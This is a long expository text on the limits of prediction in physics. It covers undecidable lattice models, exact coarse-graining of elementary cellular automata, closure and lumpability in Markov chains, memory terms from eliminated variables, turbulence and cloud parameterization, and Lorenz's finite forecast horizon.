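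After an initial stage, τ₂ equals −2ᵏ at step k as long as the machine has not halted in any of the squares removed so far. If it does halt, a positive term appears at some step k_h and grows at least in proportion to 4^(k − k_h). The negative term only doubles at each step, so the positive term eventually outgrows it and the flow turns toward a different fixed point. Two systems with almost the same φ can therefore follow the same path for k_h steps and then separate. No algorithm can compute k_h in general, because that would reveal how long the machine takes to halt.

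This flow is harder to predict than a chaotic one, because even an exact value of φ is not enough to predict it, although each step is computable. Ordinary renormalization works because most microscopic details fade, leaving a few important numbers. Here φ remains in the interactions at every step, so coarse-graining preserves the entire program.

### Finite size, temperature and noise

*Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) stresses that undecidability is a feature of a mathematical model, not of a physical system. A real magnet has a definite, measurable magnetization. As with cellular automata, the undecidability also depends on something being infinite, and real samples are finite.

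Gu and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that phase transitions and renormalization also apply strictly only to infinite systems, yet physicists need both to understand real materials. But the infinite limit is useful for ordinary materials because large samples come close to it. In the undecidable models, a sample may have to be larger than any computable bound before it resembles the limit, in which case the limit is little help in predicting how a sample of realistic size behaves.

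For finite systems, the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Gu and Perales show that deciding whether a finite Ising lattice has a configuration below a given energy is NP-complete. A proposed configuration is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Predicting the long-run average of a quantity in a quantum system is a related problem, and it is undecidable for infinite systems. *More on Intractability of Thermalization* (2025) finds that a version for finite lattices is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

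Researchers often simulate lattices of increasing size and extrapolate. Bausch and colleagues warn that this can fail because the phase may change without warning at an enormous size. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) gives a precise version of this problem for the question of whether lattices of every size have a state that satisfies all their local interactions at once. For each number of possible states per site, checking some finite lattice size settles the question. But no computable formula gives a sufficient size for every number of states, so researchers who have found no conflict cannot in general tell whether they have checked large enough lattices.

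All these magnetization and phase results concern absolute zero. At higher temperatures, some gates would give the wrong output. If an error raises the energy by ten times the thermal energy, about one isolated wire in 22,000 fails, and a long computation would need a way to correct these errors. Gu and colleagues expect their result to extend to positive temperatures but do not prove it.

For classical lattice models, Gayral, Sablik and Taati (2023) prove in *Characterisation of the Set of Ground States* that the pressure, which determines the free energy per site, is computable at any positive temperature. The magnetization is the slope of the pressure as the external field changes, so it should be computable too, except where several phases coexist and the slope is not well defined. But the same paper also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every two-dimensional model, whether it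 approaches a definite state as it cools toward absolute zero or keeps switching between different ones.

Tiny imperfections can also remove undecidability. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, studied a related one-dimensional model in which markers divide a chain into segments that each hold a computation. Each marker adds exactly 1/2 to the energy, which cancels nearly all of the −1/2 that a segment contributes. A segment of w sites therefore lowers the total energy by at most 1/2^(2^w), and the construction depends on this tiny reduction. Adding any small amount ε to each marker's energy outweighs the reduction in long segments. Only machines that halt within a short segment then affect the result, and a finite calculation can check them all. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, no segment of nine or more sites can lower the energy.

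No real material has interactions that are exact to 100 decimal places, so this chain has little bearing on real materials. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia consider it unclear whether the two-dimensional model from 2015 is equally fragile, because it relies on a rigid tiling pattern instead of a single cancellation. The model with the uncomputable phase diagram uses the chain's markers and may be fragile in the same way. Bausch and colleagues show that it is robust to small changes in φ, but they leave other changes to its interactions as an open problem.

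The original proof for the chain also requires the chain to have ends. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) shows that even for an infinite chain without ends, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the gap is above zero, although a computer can produce upper bounds that converge to the gap.

*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) considers it debatable whether such results are only a mathematical artifact of the theories. So far they all come from interactions designed to carry out a computation. Watson and colleagues describe their own model as highly artificial, and Bausch and colleagues say it is open whether any remotely natural system is undecidable. The phase may well be computable for many simple models, and mathematicians have completely solved the gap problem for one family of quantum chains. Near an ordinary critical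 point, renormalization provides a guarantee that the undecidable models lack, which is that the effects of irrelevant details shrink by a known factor each time the lattice doubles in size. Physicists can therefore extrapolate from a few finite lattices and estimate the error.

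## Coarse-graining cellular automata exactly

Renormalization usually gives an approximate description of a large system. Cellular automata are simple enough that researchers can look for a coarse rule that makes no errors for any starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld described a systematic search for such rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and published a longer account in 2006. They wanted to know whether a system whose exact state can't be predicted without simulating every step could still have a coarse version that can.

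### The method

The search has four steps:

1. Choose a number N and divide the row into blocks of N cells, called supercells.
2. For every combination of three adjacent blocks, run the original rule for N steps and record the resulting middle block. Three blocks are enough, because an influence travels at most one cell per step.
3. Choose a projection P that gives each possible block a coarse value, with at least two blocks sharing a value.
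4. Check whether combinations with the same three coarse values always produce middle blocks with the same coarse value. If they do, the results form the table of a coarse rule. If they don't, try another projection or another N.

Let F(x₁, x₂, x₃) be the middle block after N steps, starting from the blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. The coarse rule g must satisfy

P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for every choice of the three blocks. This means that evolving the cells and then projecting gives the same result as projecting first and then evolving the coarse row. If this is true for one coarse step, it is true for any number of them. Someone who wants only the coarse values can therefore project the starting row once and ignore the cells from then on. The coarse row has 1/N as many cells and needs 1/N as many steps, so a serial computer does roughly 1/N² of the work. The saving is much larger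 if the coarse rule has a shortcut of its own.

Rule 128 is a good example to work by hand. It makes a cell 1 only if the cell and both its neighbours are 1s, so every run of 1s loses one cell from each end at every step. With N = 2, three blocks contain six cells. After two steps, the left cell of the middle block is 1 only if the first five cells were all 1s, and the right cell is 1 only if the last five were.

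| Three blocks at the start | Middle block after two steps |
|---|---|
| 11, 11, 11 | 11 |
| 11, 11, 10 | 10 |
| 01, 11, 11 | 01 |
| Any of the other 61 combinations | 00 |

Let P give the block 11 the value 1 and the other three blocks the value 0. The middle block then ends with the value 1 only if all three blocks started with the value 1. That is rule 128 again, so rule 128 is its own coarse version. Here is an example in which all cells beyond the edges are 0s:

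```
cells at the start           00 11 11 11 10 11
cells after two steps        00 00 11 10 00 00

coarse row at the start       0  1  1  1  0  1
coarse row after one step     0  0  1  0  0  0
```

Projecting the second row of cells gives 0 0 1 0 0 0, which matches the coarse row.

A projection that instead gives a block the value 1 if it contains at least one 1 would fail. The blocks 11, 11, 11 and the blocks 10, 10, 10 both have the coarse values 1, 1, 1, but the first three lead to 11 and the second three to 00, so no coarse rule could give the right answer for both.

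### The search for projections

There are 2^N possible blocks, and a projection onto two values gives each of them a 0 or a 1. Excluding the two projections that give every block the same value leaves 2^(2^N) − 2 to try.

| N | Possible blocks | Projections onto two values | Combinations to check for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 254 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,534 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 32,768 |
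| 7 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2,097,152 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every such projection up to N = 4. At N = 7, a computer testing a billion projections per second would need about 10²² years.

They also used a second search that allows more than two coarse values. It begins by giving two blocks the same value. If this makes two outcomes conflict, the search merges those outcomes too, and it continues until no conflicts remain or every block has the same value. At N = 7 there are only 8,128 pairs to start from. Trying all of them will find a valid projection if one exists at that block size, but the coarse rule may have dozens of values and be no easier to understand than the original.

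Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a faster way to test whether one given rule is a coarse version of another. Their program assigns coarse values to blocks one at a time and checks each combination of blocks as soon as the values it needs are assigned. For example, suppose the program is trying to reduce rule 196 to rule 192 with N = 2, and has given 00 the value 0 and 01 the value 1. Under rule 196, the blocks 00, 01, 00 still have 01 in the middle after two steps, so the coarse value should be 1. But rule 192 turns 0, 1, 0 into 0, so the program can reject all four projections that begin this way without assigning values to 10 and 11. At N = 4, checking early reduced the number of comparisons from 16.7 billion to about 80 million, and a laptop could complete the search up to N = 7.

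### Rule 146

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. They tried and found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both.

Their most striking success was with rule 146, which produces class 3 disorder. The rule makes a cell 1 if the cell and both its neighbours are 1s, or if the cell is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. With N = 3 and a projection that maps 111 to 1 and every other block to 0, the coarse rule is the simple rule 128.

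This is because under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. A new 1 requires 111, 100 or 001 in the row before. If the first of the three new 1s came from 100, the second would have to come from 001, and the third from 010 or 011, which both give 0. If the first came from 001, the second would have to come from 010 or 011. So all three must come from 111, which requires five 1s in a row. Runs of 1s therefore shrink from both ends, exactly as they do under rule 128, regardless of the surrounding cells.

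The projection discards two kinds of detail, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call irrelevant and relevant. A detail is irrelevant if it makes no difference to the original cells after N steps. With N = 6, rule 146 has two pairs of blocks whose members differ only in irrelevant detail. Merging each pair reduces the 64 block values to 62, and the coarse rule still reproduces all of the long-run behaviour. Larger blocks allow more merging, but even with N = 11 the search eliminated only 652 of 2,048 values, or 32%. The resulting coarse rule is as disordered as the original.

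A detail is relevant if it changes the later cells. The blocks 000 and 010 both have the coarse value 0 in the reduction to rule 128, but replacing one with the other can change the later cells over an ever wider region. The coarse row is still correct, because the altered cells never form a solid block of 1s that would not have formed anyway. The simplification here comes from giving up most questions about the row.

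The coarse description retains little information. If a fair coin decides each starting cell, a given block consists entirely of 1s after 12 steps only if 27 particular cells all started as 1s, which has a probability of one in 134 million. Even if the original row has a million cells, the coarse row usually contains only 0s after 12 steps. This forecast is correct, but it gives no information about the disorder that continues in the original cells.

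### Patterns that cannot return

Rule 146 is not known to be computationally irreducible. Rule 110 is universal, so it is a better test. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to rule 0, which turns every cell into a 0. Their projection uses blocks of N = 5 cells and maps the block 01010 to 1 and every other block to 0.

Rule 110 can never produce 01010. A 0 can come only from 111, 100 or 000. If it comes from 100 or 000, a 1 right after it must come from 001. The next cell then comes from 010 or 011, which both give 1. So the first 0 in 01010 would have to come from 111, the first 1 from 110 and the second 0 from 100. The second 1 would then have to come from 001, so the last cell would be a 1 instead of a 0. The pattern can therefore appear only in the starting row.

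Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this coarse version is trivial. It predicts that 01010 will be absent, which is true for every starting row and every program that rule 110 might be running. They found one practical use for impossible patterns. After 21 steps, so many blocks of 21 cells are impossible that a table covering only the rest is about 3% of the full size. This reduces the computing resources the simulation needs by a constant factor but does not provide a general shortcut.

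The same trick explains most of the 240 successes. A rule is onto if every possible row has at least one predecessor. If a rule is not onto, some pattern can appear only in the starting row, and a projection that tracks a block containing this pattern reduces the rule to rule 0. *Balance in surjective CA* (2026) gives a quick way to recognize many rules that are not onto. The table of an onto rule must contain each cell value equally often. Rule 110 is not onto because its table contains five 1s and three 0s.

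Wolfram counts exactly 30 elementary rules that are onto in *Surjectivity and injectivity*. The other 226 reduce to rule 0 at some block size. Of the 30, 14 are rules like rule 90, in which a cell's new value depends only on whether the number of 1s among certain cells is odd or even. Even the exact state of these rules can be predicted with a shortcut. The remaining 16 are the rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. The 240 they did coarse-grain are therefore the 226 rules with an impossible pattern plus the 14 that were already easy to predict. Some of the 226, such as rule 146, also have more informative coarse versions, but the total doesn't show how many.

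The later searches fit this explanation. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, reported that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size, as expected if longer blocks contain more impossible patterns. Song and Grochow found 56 reductions that first appear at N = 5 or 6, and 32 of these lead to the trivial rules 0 or 255. But one of the others reduces rule 22, another class 3 rule, to rule 128. Up to N = 7, they found no coarse version for the 16 difficult rules or for rules 37, 91, 164 and 218. They presumed that larger blocks would work for the last four, and this follows from Wolfram's count because none of the four is onto.

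It is less clear whether the 16 rules have coarse versions. Dzwinel and Magiera (2015) claimed in their title, *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, that some elementary rules are irreducible. "Irreducible" here means that a rule has no coarse version, not that its exact state can't be computed quickly. Song and Grochow cited that paper in 2020 but still listed the status of the 16 as an open question. A failed search rules out only the blocks it tried, and they noted that nobody has a method for proving that one rule can't be reduced to another at any block size.

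### A universal automaton with lasting structures

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a less trivial example among other universal automata and chose one by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which has 14 possible cell values and can emulate every other cellular automaton. Its design leaves some entries in the rule table unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these with a copy operation, which leaves a cell unchanged, and found several coarse versions in which every coarse cell keeps its value forever. One of these has four coarse values and blocks of two cells, and tracks three types of persistent structure.

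This coarse-graining is more informative than the reduction of rule 110, because the coarse row depends on the starting row and shows where the lasting structures are. It is also less general, because it depends on how the unspecified entries are filled. The coarse row never changes, so it contains no information about the progress of the computation.

No choice of projection could fix this completely, because no algorithm can tell for every emulated program whether it halts. A fully predictable coarse version of a universal automaton must therefore leave out the answers to some questions about what its programs do.

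The 2004 paper also describes an automaton in which each cell has two parts, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. Ignoring the first part leaves rule 128, which is predictable but not trivial. This proves that an irreducible system can have a predictable part, but only by combining two systems that never affect each other.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude from results like these that computational irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. Their examples show that a system with no shortcut for predicting its exact state can still have one for predicting some other quantity, but not that people will care about that quantity. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule then proved universal, and its predictable coarse version gives no information about any particular starting row.

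### Who chooses the projection

Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, has a coarse version that might be useful. A 1 is a car and a 0 is an empty space, and at each step a car moves one place to the right if that place is empty. With N = 2, Israeli and Goldenfeld gave each block one of three values, depending on whether it contained zero, one or two cars, and this projection works exactly. The coarse row shows empty road, moving traffic and jams.

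With larger blocks, the number of cars no longer determines the coarse value. A block of ten cells has 1,024 possible arrangements and can contain zero to ten cars, which makes 11 possible counts. The formula that Israeli and Goldenfeld fitted to their results gives 21 coarse values for this block size. That is far fewer than 1,024 but more than 11, so some arrangements with the same number of cars must have different coarse values. They differ because the cars' positions affect the traffic that follows. This coarse version is useful, but Rule 184 is a class 2 rule, so the system was fairly simple from the start.

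Other valid projections give less natural quantities. Rule 105 makes a cell 1 when an even number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1s. With N = 2, it reduces to rule 150, which makes a cell 1 when that number is odd. The projection gives a block the value 1 if its two cells are the same and 0 if they differ. Complexity Explorer, an online course site, compares this to an edge detector in image processing. The projection preserves the outlines of large triangular patterns but loses the difference between a region of 0s and a region of 1s, so the coarse row can't be used to find the share of 1s in the original.

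Physicists usually start with an average or a majority value because they have some reason to care about it. Israeli and Goldenfeld instead accepted any projection that worked. They conclude that the choice is partly objective and partly subjective, since the system determines which projections are valid and the observer chooses among them. A forecaster usually has less freedom, because the question to be answered fixes the projection, which may not be valid.

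Large-scale behavior can sometimes be predicted without an exact coarse rule. Nobody has found one for rule 30, but the share of 1s in a long random row is easy to predict. This prediction allows a small error and applies to typical starting rows, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition must hold exactly for every row.

### Are large scales simple?

Exact coarse rules are surprisingly common. With N = 2, about a third of the elementary rules have a coarse version with two values. A two-cell block has four possible values, so the table for blocks is itself a rule with four cell values. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that only about one in 16 million random four-value rules could be reduced to two values.

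Their explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. They divide this length by the length of the string, so a string with no pattern scores about 1 and a very regular one scores close to 0. The table for blocks of N cells has 2^(3N) entries of N bits each. That is 128 bits for N = 2 and about 14.7 million bits for N = 7. But a short program can generate the whole table from the original rule, which takes only eight bits to specify. Ignoring the fixed length of that program, the complexity of the table is at most

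8 / (N × 2^(3N))

This is 1/16 for N = 2 and about 1/2,000,000 for N = 7. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that tables with so little information have regularities that make a valid projection likely, and that almost all rules therefore have a coarse version at a large enough scale.

In the first of two tests of this idea, they generated 10,000 random rules for each combination of block size and number of cell values, and checked whether each rule had a block that could not appear after N steps. The proportion of rules with such a block approached 100% as the blocks grew. This supports the conjecture as stated, but only through the trivial reduction to rule 0.

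Israeli and Goldenfeld addressed this weakness in a second experiment. They generated rule tables by choosing the first few bits at random and using a random function to compute each later bit from the ones before it. Shorter starting strings gave simpler tables. They searched for projections onto two values, then repeated the search using only projections that assigned each value to exactly half of the cell states, so that a projection could not simply track one impossible state. In both searches, the proportion of reducible rules approached 100% as the tables became simpler. Many of the reducible rules had complex behavior, especially when there were many possible cell values, so the result was not due only to rules with simple behavior.

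But these tables were artificial, not the block tables of real rules at large scales, and Israeli and Goldenfeld say they could not prove the conjecture. Low complexity alone is not enough at the block sizes searched so far. The table for seven-cell blocks of rule 30 has the same low upper limit on its complexity as the table for rule 146, but it has no known coarse version. The conjecture could still be true, because "almost all" allows exceptions. Even then, it would guarantee only that some valid projection exists, and the first experiment suggests that this projection would often be trivial.

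Israeli and Goldenfeld also noticed that their coarse rules were never more complex than the originals. The original automaton carries out every step of the coarse rule, so it must be able to do at least as much. A system can still be much more complex than its separate parts, and its large-scale pattern may be unpredictable even when each part is predictable. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) arranged three elementary rules, 36, 37 and 5, in a repeating sequence along a row. Each rule on its own soon settles into a fixed or oscillating pattern. Together they emulate rule 110 exactly if the block 100 stands for a 0 and 000 stands for a 1, with three steps of the mixture for each step of rule 110. More than 90% of runs from random starting rows also settled into this behaviour.

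### Finding structure without an exact coarse rule

When a projection fails the exact test, the same coarse state can lead to several different next states. One response is to give each a probability. *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata* (2019) did this for lattice gases, which are automata whose cells hold moving particles. The coarse descriptions kept only some information about the number of particles. Keeping the coarse behaviour deterministic proved difficult, and in several examples a deterministic gas became a random process at the coarse level.

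Other researchers use coarse-graining to make structures visible, without requiring a coarse rule. Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2021) proposed several methods, including grouping blocks by how often they occur. Jain and Nichele (2023), in *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA*, applied this one to the 88 elementary rules that remain after removing mirror images and versions with 0 and 1 swapped. They ran each rule, counted how often each two-cell block occurred, and replaced common blocks with 0 and rare blocks with 1. For rule 54, this removed the repeating background and revealed diagonal tracks left by moving structures. They did not test whether one coarse row determines the next. Their method helps people see what happened in a simulation that has already been run.

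In *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata*, Pita (2026) instead looks for structure in the rule table before running the automaton. Two adjacent cells share two of the inputs that determine their next values, but some of these inputs may not matter. Under rule 18, for example, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1, so a cell that is 1 becomes 0 whatever its neighbours are. Pita calls two adjacent updates decoupled if neither shared cell is needed for both. The two updates depend on four cells, which have 16 possible patterns. Five of these patterns guarantee decoupling in rule 18, and none do in rules 30 and 110.

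For rule 18, this analysis recovers a regular pattern that earlier researchers had found in simulations, in which every second cell is 0 and the cells between them can be anything. The pattern lasts because, at the next step, all the cells in between become 0, and each of the old 0s becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. The pattern has then moved over by one place, and the free cells follow rule 90, which has a shortcut. A row that looks disordered therefore consists of regions whose interiors are easy to compute. The boundaries between regions whose patterns are out of step are difficult to track, because they wander like random walks.

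Pita also simulated all 88 rules from 50 random starting rows each. The number of patterns that guarantee decoupling had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the proportion of decoupled pairs in the simulations. A positive correlation is expected, because the proportion measures how often those same patterns occur, and a rule with more of them will tend to have a higher proportion. The count did not predict a rule's Wolfram class. It also does not reflect some kinds of structure. For example, Rule 110 has no patterns that guarantee decoupling, yet it produces the travelling structures that Cook used to build a computer.

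## When a coarse model still needs the missing detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a coarse rule only if it always gave the right next state. If a system moves at random, a coarse model can at best give the right probabilities, and even that may require the discarded detail.

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose a chain has three states, A, B1 and B2, and we merge B1 and B2 into a single state B. If B1 and B2 both move to A with probability 0.2 at each step, the merged model is exact, because the probability of moving from B to A is 0.2 whichever of the two states the system is in.

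Now suppose the probability of moving to A is 0.1 from B1 and 0.5 from B2. If a system in B has probability p of being in B1, it moves to A with probability 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p), which can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. The value of p also changes over time. The table shows what happens if the system enters B1 and B2 equally often from A and never moves directly between them.

| Steps already spent in B | Probability of being in B1 | Probability of moving to A next |
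|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.101 |

The system tends to leave B2 quickly, so if it has stayed in B for a long time, it is probably in B1. A forecaster who sees only A and B can therefore predict better by tracking how long the system has been in B, even though the original chain has no memory.

A Markov chain is strongly lumpable under a given merger if the merged version is also a Markov chain for every set of starting probabilities. Every state in a merged group must then have the same total probability of moving to any given other group. A chain is weakly lumpable if the merger works only for some starting probabilities. For example, suppose B1 moves to A with probability 0.1 and B2 does so with probability 0.5, but whenever the system enters B or stays there, a random draw puts it in B1 with probability 3/4 and in B2 with probability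 1/4. If the system also starts with that mix, B always moves to A with probability 0.2. But if someone puts the system in B2, the probability of moving to A at the next step is 0.5.

### Three kinds of closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend these ideas to processes whose history matters. They define three kinds of closure:

- Informational closure means that the history of the macrostate predicts its future as well as the full microscopic history does. The position of a puck sliding without friction is an example. One position does not reveal the puck's speed, but two successive positions do, so a separate measurement of speed would add nothing.
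- Causal closure compares two ways of sorting histories by the macroscopic future they predict, one using macroscopic histories and the other using microscopic ones. The macrostate is causally closed if the resulting groups match one to one. Setting the macrostate then gives as much control over its future as setting every microscopic detail.
- Computational closure means that merging states in the simplest model that fully predicts the microscopic process produces the simplest such model of the macroscopic process.

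Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure if the projection uses only the present microstate. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as the chain with the random draw shows. Merging B1 and B2 gives a correct two-state model, so the chain has computational closure. But knowing whether the system is in B1 or B2 allows a better prediction of the next step than knowing only that it is in B, so the chain lacks informational closure. Strong lumpability guarantees all three kinds of closure.

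The Ehrenfest model, which represents a gas in two connected chambers, has all three. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are on the left. On average, each step multiplies the left chamber's excess over n/2 by 1 − 2q/n. This resembles the decay law for the Kac ring, but here it holds for every starting arrangement because the rule includes a new random choice at each step.

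Rosas and colleagues also present the energy of an Ising magnet as causally closed. Their proof assumes that rearranging the spins never changes the energy, which is not true of a magnet whose spins interact only with their neighbours. For example, a large ring of aligned spins has the same energy with one spin reversed as it does with a block of ten adjacent spins reversed. Flipping a single spin can lower the energy in the first case but not in the second, so the energy alone does not determine what happens next.

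Closure can greatly reduce computation. In one model of refugee movements that Rosas and colleagues discuss, people in the same place follow the same probabilities, so a simulation can track the number of people in each place instead of every person. Exact closure is hard to achieve in most real systems, but the framework in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also allows approximate closure.

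A bad projection can hide the direction of a process. In *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility*, Yu, Leighton and Lynn (2025) studied a simple model of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. In the model, kinesin cycles through four chemical states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. If an observer merges states 1 and 3, the step from 1 to 2 looks like the reverse of the step from 2 to 3, so the net flow disappears and the motor seems to make no progress. Merging two adjacent states preserves the cycle. Yu and colleagues show that merging states can reduce the apparent irreversibility of a process but never increase it.

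### What eliminating a variable leaves behind

The time spent in B carried information about the hidden state. The same kind of memory appears when someone eliminates a hidden variable from a pair of equations. Let x be the variable of interest and y the hidden one:

dx/dt = ax + by

dy/dt = cx + dy

Solving the second equation for y gives

y(t) = e^(dt) y(0) + c ∫₀ᵗ e^(d(t−s)) x(s) ds

Substituting this into the first equation gives

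dx/dt = a x(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(d(t−s)) x(s) ds + b e^(dt) y(0)

This equation is still exact, but the rate of change of x now depends on more than the present value of x. The integral is a memory of past values of x, because x influenced y in the past and y influences x now. The last term depends on y(0), the hidden variable's starting value, which someone who observes only x does not know.

If d is a large negative number, both complications fade quickly. For example, let a = −1, b = 5, c = 10 and d = −100. The weight on past values of x falls by a factor of 2.7 every 0.01 units of time. Since x barely changes over so short a time, the integral is close to x(t)/100, and the memory term is close to 0.5x(t). The term with y(0) has almost vanished by time 0.1. The equation is then approximately dx/dt = −0.5x. The exact long-run decay rate is 0.4975, so this simple equation is accurate to within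 1%. Ignoring y altogether would give a rate of 1, about twice the correct value. The coarse model therefore has to include the average effect of the hidden variable, but it doesn't need the variable's actual values.

If d were −1, the weight on the past would take a full unit of time to fall by the same factor, and x would change a lot in that time. Replacing the memory term with 50x(t), as the same shortcut does, would then give x a growth rate of 49, far above the exact long-run rate of about 6.1.

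This calculation is the simplest case of the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori developed in the 1960s. For any choice of retained variables, even in a nonlinear system, the formalism gives an exact equation with three terms: one for their present values, a memory term that depends on their past values, and one that depends on the starting state of the hidden variables. Calculating the memory term exactly is usually as hard as solving the full system, but the equation becomes useful when the hidden variables settle much faster than the retained ones change. In a chaotic system, the starting-state term keeps fluctuating instead of dying away as it does here, so modellers often replace it with random noise.

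### Turbulence and clouds

Fluids have this problem. Moving air carries its own momentum, so momentum transport depends on products of velocities, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If half the air in a region moves at 5 metres per second and half at 15, the average speed is 10. Squaring that average gives 100, but the average of the squared speeds is 125, and the missing 25 cannot be calculated from the average speed alone.

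To derive the general result, write each velocity component uᵢ as an average ⟨uᵢ⟩ plus a departure vᵢ. Averaging the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density ρ, pressure p and viscosity ν gives

∂⟨uᵢ⟩/∂t + Σⱼ ∂(⟨uᵢ⟩⟨uⱼ⟩)/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂⟨p⟩/∂xᵢ + ν∇²⟨uᵢ⟩ − Σⱼ ∂⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩/∂xⱼ

Multiplying the averages ⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩ by −ρ gives the Reynolds stress. These averages add six unknown numbers at every point, and the average velocity does not determine them. An equation for them contains averages of products of three departures, the equation for those contains products of four, and so on, much as Boltzmann's pairs of molecules depended on triples. Engineers usually end this series of equations by assuming that small eddies act like extra viscosity and carry momentum from faster air to slower air.

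In *Climatic Predictability*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) explained that such an assumption is reasonable for small eddies near the ground. They adjust to a new wind pattern within a few hours, so the present wind largely determines their average effect. Large eddies may need a day or two, and by then the wind pattern has usually changed. Large eddies also carry momentum toward faster air about as often as toward slower air, whereas ordinary viscosity carries it only toward slower air. Lorenz suggested using past winds as well as present ones, which corresponds to the memory in the equation for x, and adding random numbers, which correspond to the unknown term.

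Weather and climate models also have to represent clouds and convection, the rising of warm air that produces thunderstorms. An updraft may be a few kilometres wide, while the grid cells of many global models are tens of kilometres wide. Models therefore use parameterizations, which Selz and Craig describe in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* as simplified, semi-empirical methods for processes the model cannot resolve. A typical convection scheme checks whether the air is unstable, meaning that air near the ground would keep rising if something lifted it. It then estimates how much air rises, often by assuming that convection removes the instability over a set time, and calculates the resulting heating, drying and rain.

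Cloud schemes also have to assume how humidity varies within a cell. If the relative humidity is 95% throughout the cell, no cloud forms. But if half the cell is at 85% and the other half would reach 105% without condensation, the average is still 95% and cloud forms in half the cell. Errors in such assumptions have large effects. The climate models behind the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change predicted between 1.8 and 5.6 °C of eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and clouds account for much of that range.

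Random terms matter more as grid cells shrink. If a cell contains 100 independent storms, their total effect typically varies by about 10%, but with four storms it varies by about 50%. In small cells, a scheme that always gives the average response therefore misses a lot of real variation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has multiplied the output of its parameterizations by random numbers since the late 1990s.

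Another approach, used in NeuralGCM, is to solve the usual equations for large-scale winds and use a neural network to supply the effects of convection, clouds, radiation and rain. Both parts were trained together on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. A stochastic version feeds random fields to the network, so the same large-scale state can lead to different outcomes.

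Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared this version with ECMWF's physics-based model, using 50 forecasts from each for a single start date in June 2021. For features about 400 kilometres across, the variance among NeuralGCM's first forecasts was less than a tenth of that among ECMWF's, and it did not grow to the expected level. The random fields therefore supplied too little variation at these scales. One possible reason is that part of the training ignored patterns smaller than about 500 kilometres.

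### Lorenz's finite horizon

Even a perfect model of clouds and turbulence would need an accurate starting state, and observations miss the smallest eddies. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this limits weather forecasts to a finite horizon, however good the observations become. Beyond that horizon, a forecast is no better than the long-run statistics.

An error in a small eddy soon makes the whole eddy unpredictable. That eddy disturbs eddies about twice as large, which then disturb still larger ones, until the error reaches the largest weather systems. The argument depends on how long each of these steps takes. Let E(k) be the kinetic energy at wavenumber k, which is large for small eddies. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain that if the time depends only on k and E(k), their units allow just one formula:

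t ∝ 1/√(k³E(k))

In many turbulent flows E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), so t is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of an eddy doubles k and multiplies the time t by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

Suppose that observing only the largest eddies gives a forecast horizon of T. Observing eddies half as large adds 0.63T, halving the size again adds 0.40T, and so on. With perfect observations at every scale, the total is

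T(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T

| Number of scales observed, each half the size of the last | Horizon if the largest scale alone gives 5 days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days |
| 2 | 8.1 days |
| 3 | 10.1 days |
| 5 | 12.2 days |
| 10 | 13.4 days |
| Unlimited | 13.5 days |

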